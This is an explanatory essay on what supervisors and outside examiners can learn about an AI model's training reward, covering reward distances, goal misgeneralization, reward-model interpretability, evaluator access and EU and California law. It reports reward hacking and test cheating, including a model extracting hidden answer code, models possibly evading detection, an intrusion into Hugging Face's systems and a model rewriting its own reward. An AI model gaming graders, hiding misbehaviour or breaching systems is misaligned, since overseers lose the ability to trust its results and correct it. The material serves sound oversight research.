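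Independent checks supply the missing information. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers checked a random sample of the accepted answers in full and adjusted each update to make the errors they found less likely. They removed the part of this adjustment that would have affected the acceptance rate. Correctness reached 97.2% when they checked every accepted answer and 95.2% when they checked a quarter of them. Checking a quarter took 72 checks per run, compared with about 293 for checking them all. A simpler correction that didn't protect the acceptance rate reached slightly higher correctness, at 98.4% and 96.1%, but took longer.

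A supervisor with read-only access couldn't apply this correction, because it changes the learner, but she could check accepted answers for errors. At the start, when 56% of them were wrong, she would have had a 98% chance of finding an error by checking five. If only one in 1,000 had been wrong, she would have needed to check about 3,000 for a 95% chance. Reading the checker would take the same effort at either error rate.

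The experiment makes the fault unusually easy to exploit, because the researchers supplied a wrong answer that would pass and taught the model to copy it. In ordinary training, a learner might take a long time to find such a fault, or never find it. A supervisor who reads the reward function will therefore also find faults that turn out not to matter.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

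A supervisor who can read the reward function may want to compare it with another, such as the one the developer described or the one she inferred from behaviour. Comparing them number by number would be misleading, because shaping and rescaling can make equivalent rewards look completely different.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, solve this problem with a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). Let $u(s)$ be the average reward for taking a random action in state $s$ and landing in a random state, and let $\bar u$ be the average of $u$ over all states. EPIC first replaces each reward with a corrected version:

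$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma u(s') - u(s) - \gamma \bar u$$

Suppose a programmer shapes a robot's reward with a potential of 10 at the charger and 0 elsewhere, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Moving onto the charger now gives 9 more reward. But moving off it gives 10 less, which lowers $u$ by 10 at the charger, so the term $\gamma u(s')$ falls by 9 and cancels the increase. Shaping also adds the same constant to $u$ in every state, which the last term cancels. This cancellation happens with any potential, so every shaped version of a reward has the same $C$.

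EPIC then takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two corrected rewards over a chosen set of transitions and converts it into a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Correlation isn't affected by scale, so doubling a reward doesn't change the distance. Rewards that differ only by shaping and scale have a distance of 0. If one corrected reward is the negative of the other, the distance is 1.

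EPIC can distinguish rewards that produce the same behaviour. One pair in the paper has the same best policy on a small grid as long as every move succeeds. Under one of the two rewards, the squares beside the best route carry a penalty of 4, so a learner that sometimes slips does better to accept a penalty of 1 and walk further from them. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, although a learner trained where moves never fail would behave the same way under both.

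The distance also shows how badly an inferred reward can go wrong when the behaviour looks right. Gleave and colleagues obtained rewards for a maze in several ways, then trained new agents on them, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The scores are measured by the true reward, so higher is better:

| Source of the reward | EPIC distance from the true reward | Score in the original maze | Score with the wall moved |
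| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The true reward itself | about 0 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Examples labelled with the true reward | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons between pairs of runs | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| IRL, with a reward that depends on the state | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| IRL, with a reward that depends on state and action | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

Both IRL methods train their own agent while inferring the reward. Those agents scored −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. The inferred rewards were unreliable in situations that the agents rarely visited, and judging the rewards by the agents' scores would have missed this.

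EPIC doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so a supervisor can use it without knowing where the learner will work. But it treats some rewards as different even when the difference couldn't affect any policy in a given environment. For example, it distinguishes rewards of 4 and 0 for two equally likely outcomes from rewards of 2 and 2. Its guarantee also weakens as reward values get larger, even if they are large only because of shaping.

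Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that use the transition probabilities. One of them replaces each reward with

$$\mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V(S') - V(s)\right]$$

where $V$ is the value function of some fixed policy, such as acting at random. Averaging over $S'$ removes the effect of moving reward between outcomes, and the value terms remove shaping. After rescaling, the distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. A small distance guarantees that switching to a policy that one reward prefers can't lose much under the other, relative to the range of possible returns. A large distance guarantees that some such switch would lose a lot. In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.86 for this method and 0.78 for EPIC.

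The distance between two rewards depends on the environment, so a supervisor can use it to see when a harmless ambiguity becomes serious. In the two-state environment, with the random policy as the fixed policy and a scale from 0 to 1, the distance between the two rewards is 0 while "go" works and about 0.87 once "go" fails in state A.

### A good reward can teach the wrong goal

Even if the supervisor reads the reward function and finds nothing wrong with it, the learner may still pursue something else. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from CoinRun, a video game that can generate any number of levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no reward for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end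 of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to a random place, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

To find out what the agent was pursuing, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, so its goal was closer to "move right" than to "reach the wall". Its critic, a part of the system that estimates future reward to guide training, gave the highest values to positions beside the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference to its estimates. The critic's estimates therefore matched neither the reward, which was for the coin, nor the policy, which was to move right.

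A replication, *CoinRun* (2023), used 100,000 training levels with the coin always on the right. Its standard agent outperformed a baseline by only 3.63% when the coin moved, and that gain could have come from learning to avoid monsters and lava. Varying the coin's position helped much more than varying the rest of the level. Langosco's team found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find it wherever it was.

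Langosco and colleagues compare this with the ambiguity in IRL. In the training levels, going to the coin and going to the end amount to the same behaviour, so neither the learner's experience nor an observer's evidence would favour one goal over the other. A supervisor who reads the reward should therefore ask to see the training levels too. If she noticed that the coin never moved, she could list the other goals that would have earned the same reward and test for them.

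She still couldn't be sure which of them the agent would learn. In another of the team's experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. She couldn't have predicted from the reward or the training mazes that colour would matter more than shape.

#### Does training produce agents that want reward?

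In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that we should not expect a trained agent to value reward most, though it may care about reward to a lesser degree. On this view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If someone presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin, this strengthens the robot's habits of recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later work out that the button controls its training, but it has never been rewarded for thinking about the button. It might even avoid pressing the button, because doing so would make it stop caring about rubbish. Some theorems guarantee that a learner will find the policy with the highest reward, but they require it to try everything, which no real-world agent could survive.

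Paul Christiano replied that gradient descent favours policies that get more reward. Once a model understands its situation well, it tends to get more reward by doing whatever will be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. He thought the reward would have to match the task perfectly in practice, a very strong condition, for incomplete exploration to produce an agent that cares about the task instead.

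Steven Byrnes answered that an agent might come to care about the task early on, while the task and the reward still coincide, and then avoid experiences that would change what it cares about. Lukas Finnveden found this less plausible when the reward always differs slightly from the task, as it does with human feedback, because an agent that thinks about its grader could nearly always get slightly more reward. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the researcher gwern objected that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner has since limited the argument to methods such as PPO that adjust the policy directly.

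In a follow-up, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner distinguishes wanting the reward signal itself from finding unintended ways to score well, such as writing the expected test answers into a program. Turner sees plenty of evidence for the second but little for the first. When Anthropic tried to lead Claude step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. However, Turner has come to consider reward-seeking more likely since 2022, partly because language models already know what reward is when reinforcement learning begins. One reader replied that models like o3 seem to want to "solve the task", and that what they count as the task is closer to what earns reward than to what people intended.

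The later experiments on o3 fit Christiano's prediction better than Turner's original one, because the late snapshot kept or broke promises depending on what it believed the grader rewarded. However, pleasing a grader is different from seizing control of the reward signal.

The answer affects how much a supervisor can learn by reading the reward function. If a model does whatever it thinks the grader rewards, reading the grader's code would help her predict what it will do even in unfamiliar situations, provided the model's beliefs about the grader are right. If Turner is right, she can learn from the code only which outcomes training strengthened, and she has to study the policy to find out which habits produced them.

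### When the reward is a network

The supervisor can read a short checker line by line, but she can't do that with a reward model. It is a neural network that turns a prompt and a response into a list of numbers $h$, then calculates the score as a weighted sum $w \cdot h$. Researchers built most interpretability tools for networks that write text, and many of them show which words the network is moving towards. A reward model doesn't choose words, so *reward-lens* (2026) adapts the tools to measure everything along the direction $w$, which lets a user follow how the score builds up from layer to layer. Its developers tested it on two reward models, using about 695 pairs of responses for each.

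Even without understanding the network, she can send it any text and see the score, which she can't do when the reward is hidden. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) describes how ten open reward models scored every possible one-token answer to questions about values. Models trained for similar purposes differed substantially. The models overrated common words, and their scores depended on how the researchers phrased the question. Some also showed biases towards certain identity groups, possibly as a side effect of training them to prefer harmless answers.

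An exhaustive search like this soon becomes impossible. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 16 billion two-token answers. For longer responses, the supervisor has to choose a sample, which may miss a fault. Gleave's team demonstrated this with a reward they called Mirage, which was identical to the true reward except for a large bonus near one out-of-the-way spot in the maze. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was only 0.017 on random movements and almost zero on an expert's movements, but 0.40 on a mixture of the two, which reached the spot often enough to expose the difference. Agents trained on Mirage scored about −30, as badly as those trained on the worst inferred reward. If Mirage were a few lines of code, anyone reading it could have found the bonus, but in a reward model it would be spread over the weights.

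Some methods look for the features that a reward model relies on. *RewardExplainer* (2026) learns to explain a reward model from how its scores change when the responses change, then uses the explanations to identify biases and build training data that reduce them. A supervisor with access to both the reward model and the learner could also use the learner's snapshots in this search. Training pushes the learner towards responses that score well, so she could look for kinds of response that are becoming more common, score them with the reward model, and check the high-scoring ones herself.

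### Five kinds of access

| Access | What it can establish | What it can't establish | What the supervisor has to assume |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One policy | What the learner does in the situations tested, and which rewards would explain it | Which of those rewards is the real one, or what further training in a changed environment would produce | How a reward turns into behaviour, and how the environment responds to actions |
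| A sequence of policies | What training is making more common, and sometimes the reward up to shaping before learning has finished | Which shaped version of the reward is in use, or what happened between snapshots | How the learner updates, and how many updates separate the snapshots |
| A policy with its internals | Which concepts are active when the learner acts, and sometimes a hidden objective, as in the auditing game | Whether a concept is a goal, unless someone can intervene on it, or what the training rewarded | That the tools describe the activations correctly |
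| The reward alone | Which behaviour would score well, including behaviour nobody intended | Whether the learner has found a fault, or what it has learned to pursue | That she can understand the reward and knows what the task requires |
| The reward with a policy | How far the learner falls short, and whether it exploits a fault in the situations tested | What the learner will pursue in situations unlike those tested | That the tests resemble real use, and that she can check some answers independently |

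## What access do outside examiners get, and what can they do with it?

Companies that build the leading language models decide for themselves what outsiders may inspect. Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders can often only send the model prompts and read its answers.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes fairly generous access in its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). OpenAI gave it interface access to the finished model and to a "railfree" version, along with the model's raw reasoning, a set-up guide and answers to a questionnaire. METR does not list weights, earlier snapshots, training data or graders among what it received.

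METR tried to estimate the length of the software tasks, in hours of human work, that the model could complete half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR didn't consider either number reliable.

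The evaluation showed that the model cheats, but not whether its training rewarded cheating. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes the training in general terms, as reinforcement learning that teaches models to think before they answer.

METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was so open and that OpenAI had detected and reported it. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. Ruling that out would take deep access to the company's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release evaluation doesn't provide. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research, which also had early access, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. That finding is hard to interpret for the same reason.

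### Inside the companies

Some examiners now see much more than this. The terms of METR's recent work show how much the arrangements vary:

| Work | What METR could see | The company's control over publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | The model and its reasoning, plus written answers | OpenAI could block conclusions that relied on non-public information |
| Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Their most capable internal models, with raw reasoning, and information about how they used and monitored AI | Each could redact its own information or withdraw silently, but not veto the joint report |
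| Review of Anthropic's August report on misalignment risk | The internal version of the report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, and did neither |
| Staff placed at Anthropic since October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see | Anthropic can require redactions in set categories, but has no veto |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* presents the results of the four-company pilot. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight.

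In the pilot, METR did learn something about what the training rewarded. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the team considered the incentives that the companies' training processes created, and relied on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Those statements are useful information about the reward, but a supervisor who cannot read the graders to check them has to trust the company.

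The placement at Anthropic may go further. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. OpenAI had announced no similar plan by mid-October. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. If Anthropic's own risk assessors can read the graders, METR's staff presumably can too.

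METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes studying whether training suppresses the evidence of misalignment rather than the misalignment itself. Outside examiners can hardly answer that without knowing which behaviour the training penalised.

Outside researchers from Apollo also worked with intermediate snapshots for the o3 study, though that was a joint project with OpenAI. Government institutes sometimes get deeper access too. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release tests by the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

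Outside examiners may have limited time as well as limited access. Charnock and colleagues report that the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. With less than three weeks, evaluators usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones.

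### Is it enough to query the model?

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that rigorous audits need more than black-box access. A model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so the auditor's choice of prompts shapes what she finds. A developer who knows the tests can also fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. And an auditor who sees only the final output can't tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it.

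Much of the evidence for giving examiners white-box access comes from attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. With access to gradients, an attacker can calculate which changes to an input will do the most damage instead of searching by trial and error. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on open models and then trying them on these closed ones. Fine-tuning gives further evidence, since training a model on a small number of harmful examples can undo its safety training and reveal abilities that ordinary prompts did not.

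Casper and colleagues also expect interpretability tools to support stronger conclusions. For example, an auditor might worry that a model flatters users by adapting to their politics. If no classifier could predict users' politics from the model's activations, that would be better evidence against such flattery than any number of normal answers.

The later AuditBench experiments weaken this part of the case, because the most helpful tools there didn't need access to activations. The argument about attacks and fine-tuning doesn't depend on interpretability tools, and neither does the case for outside-the-box access to data, code and documentation. For example, researchers found child-abuse material in widely used training datasets by examining the data. An auditor who learns that a developer collected feedback from an unrepresentative group can look for the biases that group would reward,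 which is a small example of what reward access offers.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum because it works for any kind of model, carries fewer risks than deeper access and gives direct evidence about the audited system. The paper also maintains that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That was a reasonable assumption for many AI systems in 2024, but it doesn't hold for a model that behaves differently when its inputs look like a test.

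### Security, secrecy and cost

Companies have real reasons to limit access. An evaluator who can see a model's log-probabilities may be able to work out details of its architecture, and one who is given a version that never refuses requests could misuse it. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several companies might carry know-how from one to another.

Hackers also target examiners. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March 2026, and that in May it caught others probing its systems through an interface it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses.

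Casper and colleagues think companies can reduce these risks to a level similar to that of risks they already accept. An interface can let auditors run calculations on a model's internals without copying its weights. Auditors who need unrestricted access can work on the company's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Contracts can require auditors to keep secrets, as they do for employees. Employees may be the larger risk, since AI companies regularly hire from one another.

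Even when an examiner sees everything, the public may not. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the redactions targeted information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. A developer would probably also object to publishing a reward function, since a competitor could use a good one to train its own model.

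Access also takes staff time, because someone at the company has to build the secure interface, answer questions and supervise visitors. A long evaluation can delay a release, and if the model changes during the evaluation, the company may release a version that nobody outside has tested.

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, matched to the stakes. At the lowest level, which might suit a minor update, evaluators get black-box access and minimal information. For a significant jump in capabilities, they would get grey-box access and substantial information, such as the proportion of the training data that covers topics with dangerous uses. At the highest level, which might suit a model whose release depends on the results, they get white-box access and comprehensive information, including controlled searches of the training data.

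This scheme doesn't cover reward access, but a company could divide it into levels in the same way. It could start by describing the reward in writing, then let examiners submit responses and see the scores, and finally let them read the code on its premises. Examiners who saw only the scores could miss a hidden bonus like the one in Mirage.

### What the law allows

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers of this kind. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), a report by a Chinese business news outlet, sets out the main powers:

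| Article | What the Commission can do |
| --- | --- |
| 91 | Request documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand the access it needs |
| 93 | Order the developer to take corrective measures |
| 101 | Impose fines |

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The EU has postponed its separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026), but this doesn't delay the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

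Two provisions of the Act are directly relevant to a hidden reward. Annex XI requires developers to document their training methods and what the model "is designed to optimise for". Article 92 allows the Commission to request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. A written description of the training goal could be vague, and the Act doesn't specify whether source code includes the graders used in training. But the Commission, unlike METR, has a legal basis for its requests.

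The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for developers whose models pose systemic risks (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

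California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to disclose information but doesn't entitle outsiders to inspect a model or read its reward function. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) mentions it among recent legal frameworks when discussing policymakers' growing attention to the loss of control over AI. Large developers of frontier models must publish a safety framework and, before releasing a new model, a summary of their risk assessments that states how far outside evaluators took part. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who warn of serious dangers.

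### Auditing prices without knowing costs

Competition regulators face a similar problem with pricing algorithms. A regulator can see what a seller charges but not what each sale costs the seller, so she can't tell directly whether a high price reflects high costs or collusion with a rival.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a test based on regret. For example, two similar hotels each have 100 rooms, charge €100 a night and fill 50 rooms. Either could fill all 100 by cutting its price to €90. If each occupied room costs the hotel €30 a night, the cut would raise its nightly profit from €3,500 to €6,000. A hotel that was competing would make the cut, so keeping the price at €100 night after night looks like collusion.

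To measure this, let $p_t$ be the price in round $t$, $x_t(p)$ the number of units the seller would sell in that round at price $p$, and $c$ the cost per unit. The seller's calibrated regret over $T$ rounds is

$$R(c) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p}\max_{p'}\sum_{t:\,p_t=p}\left[(p'-c)\,x_t(p') - (p-c)\,x_t(p)\right]$$

For each price the seller charged, the formula finds the alternative that would have earned the most in the same rounds and adds up the missed profit. Ordinary regret compares the seller's whole record with a single fixed price, which can hide overcharging. If the hotel also charges €200 on conference nights, when it always fills up, a single price might not earn as much in total, even though the hotel overcharges on all the other nights. Calibrated regret reveals this overcharging because it is calculated separately for the €100 nights.

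The regulator doesn't know $c$, so she calculates the regret for every cost she considers plausible and takes the lowest result. In the hotel example, the missed profit is $4{,}000 - 50c$ euros a night. If she knows that a room costs at most €50, the hotel misses at least €1,500 in profit a night. If she can't rule out a cost of €80, the lowest regret is zero and the hotel passes.

The test has a target level of regret, $\bar r$. With high probability, it passes any seller whose true regret is at most $\bar r$ and whose records are adequate, and fails any seller whose lowest plausible regret is at least $2\bar r$. Sellers in between could get either result.

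To let the regulator estimate what the hotel would have sold at other prices, the algorithm has to vary its prices at random and record the probability of each one, along with the prices and sales. If it charges €90 on a random 5% of nights, the regulator can use those nights to estimate sales at €90 on the other nights. Hartline and colleagues require that a seller with a good algorithm can adapt it to keep such records with a limited loss of profit and time.

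*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) drops the requirement that the algorithm sometimes try every price. Its experiments also confirm the weakness in the hotel example. A regulator who knows very little about a seller's costs may fail to detect prices above the competitive level, and would then have to investigate the costs.

If a seller fails the test, no plausible cost makes its prices a good response to the market. The cause may be collusion, but a badly designed algorithm would fail too. If the seller passes, its prices are consistent with competition at some plausible cost, which may not be the seller's real cost.

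The supervisor of a language model has many more unknowns than a single cost, so she couldn't simply copy the test, though she could use the same approach to records. If a regulator told developers in advance to keep their snapshots, graders and training logs, an examiner could investigate a problem that nobody had noticed at the time.

### What an examiner can do with her findings

An examiner who can't change the learner can still publish her findings if her contract allows it. METR has published several disagreements with Anthropic. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match changes covered by an updated review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section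 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

Publication is a weaker check when the examiner needs the company's goodwill to continue its work. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but it acknowledges that its working relationships with the companies affected the four-company pilot. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. The terms of its placement at Anthropic give METR more independence. According to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data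 and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

An outside examiner can also warn the company privately, which lets the company fix a fault without the public learning how to exploit it. During the pilot, METR gave each company a private report before writing the public one. A private warning works only if the company acts on it, and outsiders can't see whether it has.

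Outside examiners can advise against a release only if they get access early enough to finish their work beforehand, and their advice can't undo harm already done inside the company. The Decoder reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, METR called for independent investigations of serious incidents, in which outside experts could run the models involved and analyse their training data. They could then look for the cause in the training, but they would also need access to the graders to check whether the reward had encouraged the behaviour.

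Only a body with legal powers can stop a company that refuses to listen. In the EU, anyone can complain to the AI Office about a suspected breach, and people who work with AI developers can use a confidential whistleblower channel. California also accepts reports of critical safety incidents from the public. The authorities need such information. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company's blog post. An examiner who sees cheating spread from one snapshot to the next may not be able to prove that training rewards it, but she can give the Commission a reason to ask for the graders.
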